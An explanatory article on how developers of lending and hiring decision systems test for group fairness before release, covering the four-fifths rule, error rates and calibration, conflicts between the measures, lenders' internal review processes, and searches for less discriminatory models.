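# Fairness self-assessment by AI developers before release

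## What a fairness self-assessment before release measures

In a fairness self-assessment, the developer of a decision system checks whether the system treats groups of people differently, usually groups defined by a characteristic that discrimination law protects, such as sex or ethnicity. A decision system is software that makes or recommends decisions about people, such as whether to interview an applicant, grant a loan or inspect a benefits claim. Some banks and government agencies build their own systems; in hiring, a specialist vendor often builds one that many employers use. Before release, the system has not been used on real applicants, so the developer has to run the check on stored data about other people.

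*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how the hiring vendor pymetrics, which screened job applicants by how they played a set of online games, tested its models before release. For each client, the company trained a separate model to distinguish the client's high performers in a job, typically 50 to 100 people, from a comparison group in its own database. It then ran the model on a different set of players, usually more than 10,000, who had volunteered their sex and ethnicity, and compared how often the model would recommend each group. The company built this test set to hold equal proportions of each group, which a real pool of applicants seldom does. If it couldn't find a model that passed, it released none.

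### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Take a lender with a new model for approving loans (the figures are invented). Before release the lender runs the model on 1,000 old applications, 800 from people in group A and 200 from people in group B. The model approves 400 in group A and 76 in group B. The selection rate, s, is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, and the impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group:

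s(A) = 400 ÷ 800 = 0.50

s(B) = 76 ÷ 200 = 0.38

impact ratio of B = s(B) ÷ s(A) = 0.38 ÷ 0.50 = 0.76

Under the four-fifths rule, a US guideline for employers, an impact ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, meaning a gap in selection rates large enough to call for justification. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US employment discrimination law, and three other federal bodies adopted the rule in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The model fails this test, though a lender that uses it is applying a hiring standard to lending.

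A ratio alone takes no account of luck. The usual remedy is a two-proportion z-test, which compares the gap with the variation that chance would produce if the model really favoured neither group. Write n(A) and n(B) for the numbers of applicants and p for the approval rate of everyone together:

p = (400 + 76) ÷ (800 + 200) = 0.476

z = (s(A) − s(B)) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n(A) + 1/n(B))] = 0.12 ÷ 0.0395 ≈ 3.0

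By convention, a gap is statistically significant if its z, ignoring the sign, is 1.96 or more. Chance alone produces a gap that large about one time in twenty, and one with a z of 3.0 or more about one time in four hundred. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) counts adverse impact only where the ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96. The lender's model meets both conditions.

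The two tests can disagree. With a quarter as many applicants (100 of 200 approved, and 19 of 50), the ratio is still 0.76 but z drops to 1.5. With ten times the original number, and approval rates of 50% and 45%, the ratio passes at 0.90 but z reaches 4. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, an early statistical study, found that the rule can often lead to large errors of both kinds. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that fairness measures generally have the same problem, because comparing a single number with a fixed threshold raises false alarms in small groups and misses real disparities in large ones.

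Under the text published by the EEOC (2024), a ratio below four-fifths will "generally" count as evidence of adverse impact. A higher ratio may also count if the difference is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged a group from applying. A ratio below four-fifths may not count if it rests on small numbers, or if a special recruiting drive has made the pool of applicants unusual. So 0.8 is a rule of thumb, and a developer that treats 0.79 as a failure and 0.81 as a pass is applying it more strictly than the text supports.

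The ratio also depends on choices unrelated to how the model was trained, such as the cut-off. pymetrics sorted applicants into tiers, typically at the 50th and 70th percentiles of the scores. A model can pass at one cut-off and fail at the other, so the company tested both. Clients could also set their own cut-offs. Another choice is whether to pool jobs. Bommasani and colleagues compute the ratio separately for each position, because the US guidelines treat each job separately and a pooled figure can hide a gap in some jobs. Evaluation under the guidelines also starts with the whole selection process, including interviews, and then moves to its parts, but a vendor testing before release can measure only its own part.

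### Error rates and calibration

Nothing so far depends on whether the model's decisions were any good. Suppose now that the lender, under an older and looser policy, had granted all 1,000 loans, and so knows who repaid. In group A 600 of 800 people did (75%), in group B 90 of 200 (45%). Statisticians call these shares the base rates. Set against the new model's decisions, the records look like this:

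| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, repaid | 360 | 54 |
| Approved, defaulted | 40 | 22 |
| Refused, repaid | 240 | 36 |
| Refused, defaulted | 160 | 88 |

A false positive here is an approval for someone who defaulted, and a false negative is a refusal for someone who repaid. The rates are:

false positive rate = approved defaulters ÷ all defaulters: 40 ÷ 200 = 20% in A, 22 ÷ 110 = 20% in B

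false negative rate = refused repayers ÷ all repayers: 240 ÷ 600 = 40% in A, 36 ÷ 90 = 40% in B

The error rates are identical for both groups, so the model that failed the four-fifths rule passes this test, which researchers call equalized odds. The results differ because the selection rate covers everyone who applied, while each error rate covers only people with the same outcome. A person who would repay has a 60% chance of approval in either group, but group B has fewer such people in the lender's files. Which error does the harm depends on the system. In lending, a false negative denies a loan to someone who would have repaid it. In a system that flags benefit claims for fraud, the "positive" is the flag, so a false positive sends an inspector to an honest claimant.

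Calibration concerns the score behind the decision. Many models give each applicant a probability, v, and a calibrated model is one whose probabilities come true in every group:

share who repay, among members of group g with score v = v, for every score v and every group g

If a score is well calibrated, about 70 of every 100 people who receive a 0.7 should repay, in both group A and group B. Predictive parity is a coarser check that compares the share of approved people who repay in each group, so it needs the decisions but not the scores. The lender clearly fails this check, because the share is 360 ÷ 400 = 90% in group A and 54 ÷ 76 = 71% in group B. Even a well-calibrated score can fail it, because the approved members of one group may have scores closer to the cut-off than those of the other.

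Calibration alone is a weak guarantee. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) points out that a model can be calibrated without learning anything about individuals if it gives every member of a group that group's base rate. If the base rates were 0.75 for group A and 0.45 for group B, a lender with a cut-off at 0.5 would approve everyone in group A and nobody in group B, even though the scores are perfectly calibrated.

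### Why the measures conflict

The lender's results are no accident of the chosen figures. Write b for a group's base rate, TPR for the true positive rate (the share of repayers whom the model approves, here 60%) and FPR for the false positive rate. The selection rate is then

s = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × b

which gives 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.50 for group A and 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.38 for group B. Since the error rates are the same, the whole gap of 12 points comes from the difference in b. The lender could keep equal error rates and close the gap only if TPR equalled FPR, that is, if the model approved defaulters as readily as repayers. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) calls that case impractical, which is putting it mildly.

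Predictive parity has the same problem. The share of approved people who repay is TPR × b ÷ s. When two groups have the same error rates but different base rates, this share also differs, unless the model never approves a defaulter. The general result comes from work by Kleinberg and colleagues and by Chouldechova. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) summarized the lesson as "you can't have it all". *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) states that no system can satisfy both calibration and equalized odds unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

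Suppose the lender tries to fix the problem by changing only group B's cut-off. With a stricter cut-off, it approves 40 people in group B, of whom 36 repay. With a looser one, it approves 100, of whom 64 repay.

| | Impact ratio | Repayers refused | Defaulters approved | Approved who repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, 400 approved | – | 40% | 20% | 90% |
| Group B, 40 approved | 0.40 | 60% | 4% | 90% |
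| Group B, 76 approved | 0.76 | 40% | 20% | 71% |
| Group B, 100 approved | 1.00 | 29% | 33% | 64% |

Group B matches group A on repayment among approved applicants if the lender approves 40 people in group B, on both error rates if it approves 76, and on the approval rate if it approves 100. No setting matches on all of these measures. To equalize both approval rates and repayment, the lender would have to approve 100 people in group B of whom 90 repay. The model would then have to identify every sound borrower in group B, although it misses 40% of them in group A.

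Someone therefore has to judge which equality matters, because it can't be calculated. A person who thinks the gap in repayment is a result of past exclusion has reason to look at approval rates. A creditworthy borrower in group B cares about the false negative rate. The last column is closest to the lender's interest, and perhaps also to that of the marginal borrower, whom an unaffordable loan can hurt. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), a survey of the measures, relays the advice to choose between calibration and equalized odds according to the application.

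The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending, was about which measure of fairness to use. The news organisation ProPublica objected that the tool's errors fell more heavily on Black defendants. The company behind COMPAS answered that calibration was the better measure and that the tool satisfied it. Both sides could be right about the numbers. Philosophers have since debated the question without settling it. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. It observes that in criminal justice the base rates of men and women differ far more than those of any racial groups, so anyone who demands equal rates has to specify which groups to compare. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) defines unfairness as prima facie wrongful discrimination, and concedes that this definition is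 a stipulation.

*Fairness Metrics* also lists what the developer can observe among the grounds for choosing a measure. The lender in the example had lent to everybody, but a real lender usually learns about repayment only from the people it approved, and an employer never finds out how a rejected applicant would have done the job. Selection rates can be calculated without knowing these outcomes, which probably partly explains why hiring vendors report them and seldom report error rates.

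### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and less discriminatory algorithms

US employment law, under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, separates two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute such as race or sex. Wilson and colleagues note that developers often translate this into a ban on using the attribute as a model input. The disparate impact doctrine requires an employer to justify a neutral rule that has unequal effects. It goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school education or a pass in an intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither had much to do with job performance.

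In these terms, the lender's impact ratio of 0.76 is evidence about impact but not about treatment, and the same would be true of a good ratio. Ferrara argues that leaving group membership out of the inputs does not settle whether the model treats groups equally, since other inputs can stand in for it. A model may also favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the two biases cancel and the selection rates are equal. The separate cut-off for group B in the table above would remove the disparity in impact by treating the groups differently.

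That conflict is central to a current legal dispute. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), declaring the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule unconstitutional and arguing that they press employers into race-based decisions. The EEOC plans to withdraw the guidelines through a final rule projected for November 2026, which would take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Title VII remains in force, including disparate-impact liability.

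A disparate-impact claim under the statute has three steps. The claimant shows that a particular practice causes the unequal effect. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. When the practice is a model, such an alternative is called a less discriminatory algorithm (LDA), meaning another model that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller gap between groups. In the lender's case, an LDA would be a second model that lost no more money to defaults and approved 396 people in group A and 84 in group B, which would raise the impact ratio to 0.85. LDAs can exist because many models of similar accuracy decide differently about individuals, and developers look for them by retraining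 with other features or settings. The idea predates machine learning, as the 1978 guidelines already told employers to prefer the procedure with the lesser adverse impact when choosing among procedures of substantially equal validity.

### Stress tests and outside examinations

The figure of 0.76 belongs to one model, one set of records and one mix of applicants. A stress test repeats the measurement after the developer has deliberately changed one of these conditions:

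- **The model.** The lender retrains it with different features or settings, or moves the cut-off for everyone, and computes the ratio again.
- **The data.** The lender deletes some incomes or falsifies some repayment records, perhaps more of them in group B, to learn how far the result depends on clean files.
- **The groups.** The lender changes the share of applicants who come from group B, or splits the group by age and sex, which leaves fewer people behind each rate.

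Examinations also differ in who controls them. In a self-assessment, the developer picks the data, the measure and the pass mark. In an assurance audit, an outside auditor gives an opinion on tests that the company ran. In a cooperative audit, outsiders run their own tests with access to the company's code and data, within a scope the company has agreed to. Wilson and colleagues introduced the term "cooperative audit" for their examination of pymetrics, which they limited to five questions about the fairness guarantees the company claimed for its models before deployment. In an independent audit, outsiders choose their own tests and may publish what they find. Bommasani and colleagues analysed about 4 million applications screened by pymetrics in this way, under an agreement that gave the company no power to edit, restrict or veto the research.

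## Who runs the assessment and who decides on release

A developer that tests its own system must decide who in the company runs the test and who may act on the result. Companies seldom publish these arrangements. The fullest account comes from US lending, where the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has prohibited discrimination since 1974 and lenders have used scoring models for most of that time. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, asked 35 people in and around the industry how lenders test those models and what happens to the results.

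The researchers approached more than 100 people, partly through their own contacts, and developed their questions in a pilot with six participants. The 35 people interviewed were engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors from dozens of organisations. Interviews lasted up to an hour and produced about 38 hours of recordings, which the team broke down into some 1,200 notes and grouped by theme. Nobody from a small lender or a state regulator took part, and people whose work is legally sensitive may describe it favourably. The researchers also counted people rather than companies, so a practice that most participants reported isn't necessarily used by most lenders.

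### From risk rating to documentation

Every participant at a lender covered by the law described a dedicated fair lending team. Their combined accounts describe six steps, though the details vary by lender.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who can stop what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk rating | The model's purpose and its closeness to the customer | A level of testing | No one; a low rating spares the model the full test |
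| Review of inputs | The list of variables | Allowed, doubtful and banned variables | Reviewers can ban a variable |
| Group testing | The model's results, with applicants' race and sex | Measures of the gap between groups | The fair lending team can send the model back |
| Search for alternatives | The model and a limit on lost performance | An LDA, or a record that none turned up | The business side can reject an LDA |
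| Documentation | Results of the earlier steps | A memo for the regulator | No one; the memo feeds the release decision |
| Release | The memo and the team's advice | A decision to launch the model or not | An executive |

A model's fair lending rating determines how closely it is examined. Models that approve or price loans get the deepest tests because they directly affect the customer. Banks also rate their models for general soundness. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other regulators mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, ties that second rating to the model's purpose and how much business depends on it, and defines model risk by its financial consequences. A model for a small loan product could therefore rank low on the bank's general scale and high on the fair lending one.

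When reviewing inputs, staff first ask whether any variable is a protected characteristic and whether each has an intuitive link to creditworthiness. They then calculate whether any variable correlates so closely with a characteristic such as race that it acts as a proxy. According to a former regulator, lenders use the results to sort variables into red, yellow and green lists. Red variables may not be used in a model, yellow ones need further analysis, and green ones have a clear and defensible relationship to credit.

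Colour-coded lists suit a model with a few dozen inputs better than one with a thousand. *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that examines lenders, describes car lenders whose models sometimes used more than a thousand inputs. The lenders had no process to ensure that they adequately reviewed inputs before selecting them. They kept any input that seemed to improve accuracy, without assessing by how much. Reviewing inputs one by one can also miss a combination that works as a proxy.

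For group testing, participants named three measures. One is the impact ratio, which was 0.76 for the lender in the earlier example. Another is the marginal effect, in its simplest form the gap in approval rates, which was 12 percentage points there. The standardised mean difference (SMD) compares scores, so staff can use it before anyone has set a cut-off:

SMD = (mean score in A − mean score in B) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

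Lenders look for gaps that are both statistically and practically significant, but they set their own thresholds. One lawyer's institution uses a different test. It compares the model's predictions with each group's past default rate and rates the model as low-risk if its predictions don't widen the gap between groups. In the example where 75% of group A and 45% of group B repay, the lender's model fails the four-fifths rule but could pass this test if its average predictions matched those rates.

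One engineer says lenders test mostly for race and sex and take little interest in the other characteristics the statute covers, because regulators have seemed content with that. Outside mortgages, lenders generally have to infer race from names and addresses.

If the gap is too large, the lender searches for a less discriminatory alternative (LDA). Most participants said their main method was drop-one analysis, in which staff remove one input at a time and retrain the model. The former regulator said this "tends to be as far as companies go". A few participants described a much larger search, in which the lender builds thousands of candidate models with different design choices and picks the fairest within a performance tolerance of 1–2%. An engineer at one such firm said its lawyers accepted the use of demographic data because the data served only to compare models already built. By contrast,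 one lawyer's bank often skipped the statistical tests for models built on ordinary credit data, partly because staff weren't sure what they would change.

A lender that wants to launch a model despite a disparate impact writes a business justification memo. The memo lists the model's variables, performance and test results, along with any less discriminatory alternatives and the reasons for adopting or rejecting them. Some lenders are comfortable basing the justification on projected lost profit or common industry practice. One engineer said many institutions want a "credible performance" of a search for alternatives to show the regulator. CFPB examiners asked for more, telling credit card lenders to name the specific business need behind each model, set a benchmark for meeting it, and record how each alternative affected accuracy.

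### The wall between modellers and testers

Many lenders divide the work between a "first line" that builds the models and a "second line" that checks them. Often only second-line staff may see demographic data, because lenders fear disparate treatment and read the ban on deciding by race as a reason to keep data on race from anyone who builds a model. Black and colleagues think lenders exaggerate the legal risk of newer methods that use demographic data to reduce bias.

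The separation often keeps the first line from seeing the results as well. One engineer said that after a bad result, the first line learns only that it must change the model and has to guess how. Another participant said the arrangement requires two complete modelling teams. An engineer who wanted modellers to consider fairness from the start left a company partly over the issue. Participants described the separation as a serious obstacle with today's larger models, though it may have been workable when models were small and new versions were easy to produce.

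Some lenders are loosening the wall between modellers and data on race and ethnicity. In one arrangement, the first line finishes building the best-performing model before testing it for disparate impact. Another lender gives its modellers an automatic tool that estimates the bias in a draft model without showing them anyone's race or ethnicity, and limits how many times they can run it. The lawyer who described the tool worried about someone running 150 versions. By changing one input at a time and comparing the results, a modeller could work out which inputs correlate with race, and so recover much of the information the wall is meant to hide.

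The cap also makes it harder to find a fairer model, because that search depends on repeated trials. A lender that compares thousands of candidate models and one that limits how often it uses its estimator are interpreting the same statute in nearly opposite ways.

### The release decision

The business side decides whether to release a model, with advice from the fair lending team. An engineer told the researchers that company policy allows an executive to judge a less discriminatory alternative not worth the cost and launch the original model, accepting the legal risk. Several others described the same arrangement. A bank lawyer saw no duty to do otherwise: "I don't think we have to make unprofitable decisions." The hiring vendor pymetrics, by contrast, committed in advance not to release any model that failed its test.

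Much of the argument inside lenders is about how much performance an LDA may lose. Some accept no loss. One participant described modellers who had a model with a KS of 0.50 and rejected alternatives with 0.48 and 0.49. KS (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic) is the largest gap, across all cut-offs, between the share of repayers and the share of defaulters that the model would approve. At the cut-off in the earlier example, the gap is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40.

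The same participant pointed out that companies let a model in use lose 2.5% or even 5% of its performance before they retrain it. A 5% loss takes a KS of 0.50 down to 0.475. A lender that does this tolerates more decline from ageing than it will accept for fairness. Refusing a fairer model with a KS of 0.49 therefore seems hard to justify, even though the modellers can partly answer that retraining costs money and that a model starting at 0.48 will decline from there.

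Several participants wanted the regulator to specify how much loss is acceptable. Others had used the lack of a rule to try better methods than drop-one, and a fixed procedure might have discouraged them from doing so. Without a number, staff sometimes rely on persuasion; one lawyer described asking colleagues whether they would want their grandmother to know what the company was doing.

The Federal Reserve's guidance describes a stronger role for people who check models for general soundness. It calls for "effective challenge" by experts who are independent enough to stay objective and have enough standing to get changes made. Validation should normally come before first use, but an urgent business need can justify using the model first, with limits or closer monitoring. The guidance is not enforceable and does not cover generative AI.

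### A framework for internal audits from 2020

Few companies outside lending had a comparable routine when Raji, Smart and colleagues proposed one in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). Most of the group worked at Google. They borrowed from aerospace, medical devices and finance, where companies have long kept records that an auditor can follow. They illustrated the framework with two invented clients of a software consultancy, one that wants a smile detector for photo booths and another that wants a tool to screen for child abuse.

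The audit starts with scoping. The product team gives the auditors its requirements and the ethical principles it claims to follow, and the auditors produce an ethical review and a social impact assessment. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and members of marginalised groups to take part in the ethical review.

In the next stage, mapping, the auditors record who built what, interview the staff and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering for listing the ways a design could go wrong. For the child abuse tool, these failures include false positives, which may separate a family, and false negatives, which may leave a child in danger.

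During artifact collection, the auditors check that the necessary documents exist. These include a model card, which states the model's intended use and its performance for different groups, and a datasheet on where the data came from. If a document is missing, the auditors can demand it from the product team or write it themselves. The smile detector's datasheet shows that about 78% of the people in its training photos were 45 or younger.

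In the testing stage, the auditors try inputs chosen to make the system fail and rank each risk by its likelihood and severity. In the last stage, reflection, they compare the results with the stated principles, agree with the engineers on a plan to reduce the risks, and compile the whole record into a report. The company might go ahead with the smile detector after retraining it on more varied photos, but delay or cancel the child abuse tool.

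As at the lenders, leadership makes the decision with information from the auditors. Raji and colleagues also anticipated the dispute over thresholds, expecting engineers to ask how close to parity is close enough. They suggested that the field might develop tolerances like those used in safety engineering.

Some of this now resembles routine practice at Microsoft. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes an internal tool that gathers the documents required for the company's pre-deployment reviews. The company now organises its work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks, followed by a central check before release. It credits that structure to a framework from NIST, the US standards institute, so the resemblance to the 2020 stages doesn't prove that Microsoft drew on them.

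According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, the company supported more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses and reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. The reviews cover many kinds of risk besides unfairness, and the counts don't show how often a review changed or stopped a product. In its entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently mitigate. But that promise is part of its framework for frontier models, so it is little help to a team deciding whether an impact ratio of 0.76 should delay the release of a credit model.

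### What software teams test and what they omit

*Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 people at a large South American company who worked on four projects: a sign-language translator, predictive models for the energy industry, language models for education, and facial recognition.

The teams checked whether a system worked for people of different ethnicities, genders, skin tones and levels of mobility, and whether it behaved consistently on unfamiliar inputs. They also checked that the training data was balanced across groups. When they had few examples of a group, they altered images or generated synthetic ones.

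The measures they mentioned were mostly accuracy, precision and recall, which reveal a gap only if someone calculates them separately for each group. Even then, accuracy can mislead. In the lending example, the model's decision matches the outcome for 65% of group A (520 of 800) and 71% of group B (142 of 200). A team that looked only at accuracy would conclude that the model served group B better.

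The main omission was thorough testing under large changes in the data, which several participants said they had not done. One gave big differences in lighting as an example. Another named concept drift, a change over time in how the inputs relate to the outcome, which the team did not always examine. A lender would make the same omission if it tested a model on applications from good years and released it in a recession, when the favourable result might no longer hold.

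Data scientists and programmers ran most of the checks, largely with ad hoc methods, and the company's dedicated testers played a small part. Participants complained that deadlines cut the work short. The evidence is limited because the interviews lasted 15 to 25 minutes, none of the projects concerned lending or hiring, and the researchers used a language model to pick out relevant passages and checked a fifth of them against the transcripts.

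A second study, *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025), shares a researcher with the first and found similar pressures in a wider sample. In interviews with 26 practitioners across 23 countries, it found that fairness often had lower priority than model performance, deadlines and missing features.

### Insiders' access and insiders' incentives

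Raji and colleagues argue for internal audits because employees can examine a system's data and intermediate versions, and can change its design before release. Outside auditors often see only the system's outputs, because companies guard their models and training data as trade secrets, and they tend to arrive after the system has already affected people. Many lenders lose part of the internal advantage by separating the staff who can see gaps between groups from the staff who can change the model.

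Internal auditors also share their employer's interests, as Raji and colleagues acknowledge, and an audit can turn into reputation management. In the lending interviews, one lawyer said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review", and a vendor said companies test "because they're afraid of regulation". Another lawyer noted that testing without a legal mandate can add to a company's legal risk, presumably because it leaves a record of the disparity.

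Participants worried more about examinations than about lawsuits. Financial regulators can routinely inspect a lender even if they suspect nothing, whereas the EEOC relies almost entirely on complaints. Hiring vendors face no such routine examination, so they can't be assumed to have the same habits as lenders. Even in lending, the statutes do not cover companies that only sell credit scores.

Examiners have much of the access that a lender's own staff have, but no stake in the product, and the CFPB's findings suggest that this independence matters. At the credit card lenders in its 2025 report, examiners used open-source debiasing tools to look for alternative models, keeping the same type of algorithm and credit strategy. For most of the models they reviewed, they found an alternative that appeared to reduce disparities meaningfully while predicting about as well. The lenders had not searched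 adequately, despite their access. The report gives no figures and covers only selected examinations, so it doesn't show how common such alternatives are across the industry.

The pressure that participants described has weakened since the interviews. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the CFPB has removed disparate-impact liability from its lending rules and that the change is being challenged in court. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims. California's legislature, however, has passed a bill to strengthen the state's enforcement.

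## Varying the model

Less discriminatory algorithms (LDAs) can exist because equally accurate models often disagree about particular people, which researchers call model multiplicity. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) traces the idea to the statistician Leo Breiman, who called it the Rashomon effect after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

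A trained model depends a good deal on chance and habit. The developer splits the records at random into training and test sets. The algorithm may start from random numbers, which depend on a setting called the seed, and may work through the records in random order. Someone also has to pick the inputs, the type of algorithm and the cut-off. Each choice shifts the scores a little, which changes the decision for people close to the cut-off.

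Suppose the lender in the earlier example retrains with a new seed and happens to get the LDA described there, which raises the impact ratio from 0.76 to 0.85. The new model rejects four defaulters in group A whom the original approved. It also approves eight more people in group B, of whom four repaid and four defaulted, so the number of approved defaulters stays at 62.

accuracy = 666 ÷ 1,000 = 66.6%, against 66.2% before

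Only twelve of 1,000 decisions changed, so accuracy stayed almost the same, but the ratio changed a lot because group B's selection rate is based on just 200 people.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, calculated how good a model must be before arithmetic alone rules out closing the gap for free. They score a model by its utility, U = TPR − λ × FPR, where λ is the weight on approving people who default. With λ = 1, the lender's original model scores 0.40. A set of decisions with equal selection rates and at least the same utility exists as long as U is no higher than

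U* = 1 − min[n(A) ÷ all repayers, λ × n(B) ÷ all defaulters] × (b(A) − b(B))

= 1 − min[800 ÷ 690, 200 ÷ 310] × 0.30 ≈ 0.81

The lender is far from that limit, so it can't argue that its level of accuracy makes the gap unavoidable. But the theorem shows only that such decisions exist, and finding them could require knowing in advance who will repay. The lender has to measure how much of the gap a trained model can close.

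### How far the gap moves

Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) made the largest recent measurement in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, training about 4 million models on three public datasets. For each dataset and type of algorithm, they repeatedly drew a sample of 3,000 records and retrained the model 5,000 times on random parts of it. The difference in selection rates between groups often varied by about 20% between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%.

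Those figures compare extremes among thousands of models, and small samples make models less stable. Hays and colleagues expect less variation in industry, where developers may train a credit model on millions of records.

Changing the cut-off can have an effect of similar size without any retraining. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026), an ordinary model trained on census data had a 24-point gap in selection rates at a cut-off of 0.5 and a 40-point gap at 0.22. The lower cut-off reduced the gap in error rates from 39 points to 28, but it also reduced accuracy from 84% to 78%.

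Developers often put a confidence interval around a fairness result by resampling the people in the test set (bootstrapping). This interval leaves out variation from training. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compared six versions of a speech model that differed only in their random seed. For Black speakers, the group for which the model performed worst, results across the six versions spread 2.7 times as widely as the interval from a single run. A developer can ignore this spread if it releases exactly the model it tested, but not if it retrains every few months, because each retrained model may give a different result.

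Seeds don't always matter this much. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, changing the seed generally made less difference than changing the training method, except on a dataset with only 400 test records. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) reports almost no variation across 20 seeds in a vendor's early warning system, but that experiment concerned a correction applied to the system's predictions. The correction picks its target group by counting people, which a seed cannot affect.

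### Multiverse analysis

Retraining with a few new seeds varies only one of a developer's choices. Multiverse analysis, a method from psychology, repeats a study under every combination of reasonable choices. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) adapted it to fairness testing in *One Model Many Scores*, using US census data to predict which low-income people have public health insurance.

The researchers listed nine design choices, each with two to five options. The choices included whether to use race and sex as inputs, how to group ages and incomes, which of four algorithms to use, how to split the data, and where to set the cut-off. Together these gave 61,440 combinations. They trained a model for each one and recorded its accuracy and its equalized odds difference, the largest gap in true or false positive rates between any two racial groups. This difference ranges from 0, meaning equal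 error rates, to 1, the worst possible score.

The scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1 and were only weakly correlated with accuracy (0.19). Simson and colleagues calculated how much of the variation each choice explained. The way of splitting the data into training and test sets, which few developers would think of as a decision about fairness, accounted for 37.5% of it. The cut-off accounted for 8%, and the interaction between the two for another 31%. The choice of algorithm, on its own, was not among the ten largest contributors.

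The full range from 0 to 1 probably overstates how differently the models treated people. The measure takes the largest gap between any two groups, and the smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the records, so a few people can push the score to its maximum.

Developers can also exploit that weakness to manipulate their results, as the second half of the study shows. Simson and colleagues left each model unchanged and varied only the test. They compared racial groups separately or combined all minorities into one, kept or dropped the smallest groups, and used either the full test data or one of six subsets, such as Los Angeles alone. This gave 28 ways to test each model. For 94.5% of the models, the best and worst scores were at least 0.9 apart. One typical model scored 0.64 under the standard test and a perfect 0 under another. Simson and colleagues call the deliberate use of this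 freedom "fairness hacking". If a developer reports the results of all 28 tests, readers can see whether a good score depends on the choice of test.

The amount of computing is manageable, because a random 1% of the combinations identified the most important choices almost as well as the full set. Deciding which options belong in the analysis is harder. Simson and colleagues included the option of dropping small groups while strongly advising against it, so they would not defend every combination. *Re-Evaluating the Machine Learning Pipeline to Improve Fairness and Reliability* (Simson, 2026) summarises later work in which members of the public helped narrow the options. Their choices generally led to fair and accurate models, and were particularly good at ruling out the removal of whole groups.

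### Searching for a less discriminatory algorithm

A multiverse analysis describes the range of possible results, whereas a search for an LDA picks one model from that range. The lender first divides its records into three parts, for training, for comparing candidates and for a final check. It then trains a set of candidates, varying the seed, the inputs, the algorithm and its settings. On the second part of the data it measures each candidate's accuracy and impact ratio and plots one against the other. Suppose it gets these results (again invented):

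| Candidate | What the lender changed | Accuracy | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 66.2% | 0.76 |
| P | New seed | 66.0% | 0.79 |
| Q | One input removed | 65.8% | 0.81 |
| R | Three inputs removed, new settings | 65.4% | 0.85 |
| S | Different algorithm | 65.1% | 0.80 |
| T | Ten inputs removed | 62.9% | 0.93 |

The lender can discard S, since Q and R are both more accurate and have higher ratios. The choice among the rest depends on the tolerance, which is the loss of accuracy the lender will accept. With a tolerance of one percentage point it picks R, with half a point it picks Q, and with no tolerance it keeps the original. It should set the tolerance before it sees the plot. Otherwise it could choose the one that produces the model it already prefers. Finally, it tests the chosen model once on the third part of the data. If R's ratio there is 0.81, the lender should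 report 0.81 and not 0.85.

Lenders have objected that such a search could go on for ever, because the next model might always be fairer. Hays and colleagues treat this as a problem of when to stop. Let c be the cost of training one more model and b the value of a unit reduction in the gap. The developer may stop once

b × (expected improvement from one more model) ≤ c

The expected improvement from training another model is the chance that it beats the best so far, multiplied by the average size of the improvement if it does. If a developer has trained 60 models independently using the same process, the next has a 1 in 61 chance of being the best yet. In the experiments, the gain from each further model had fallen to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than ten.

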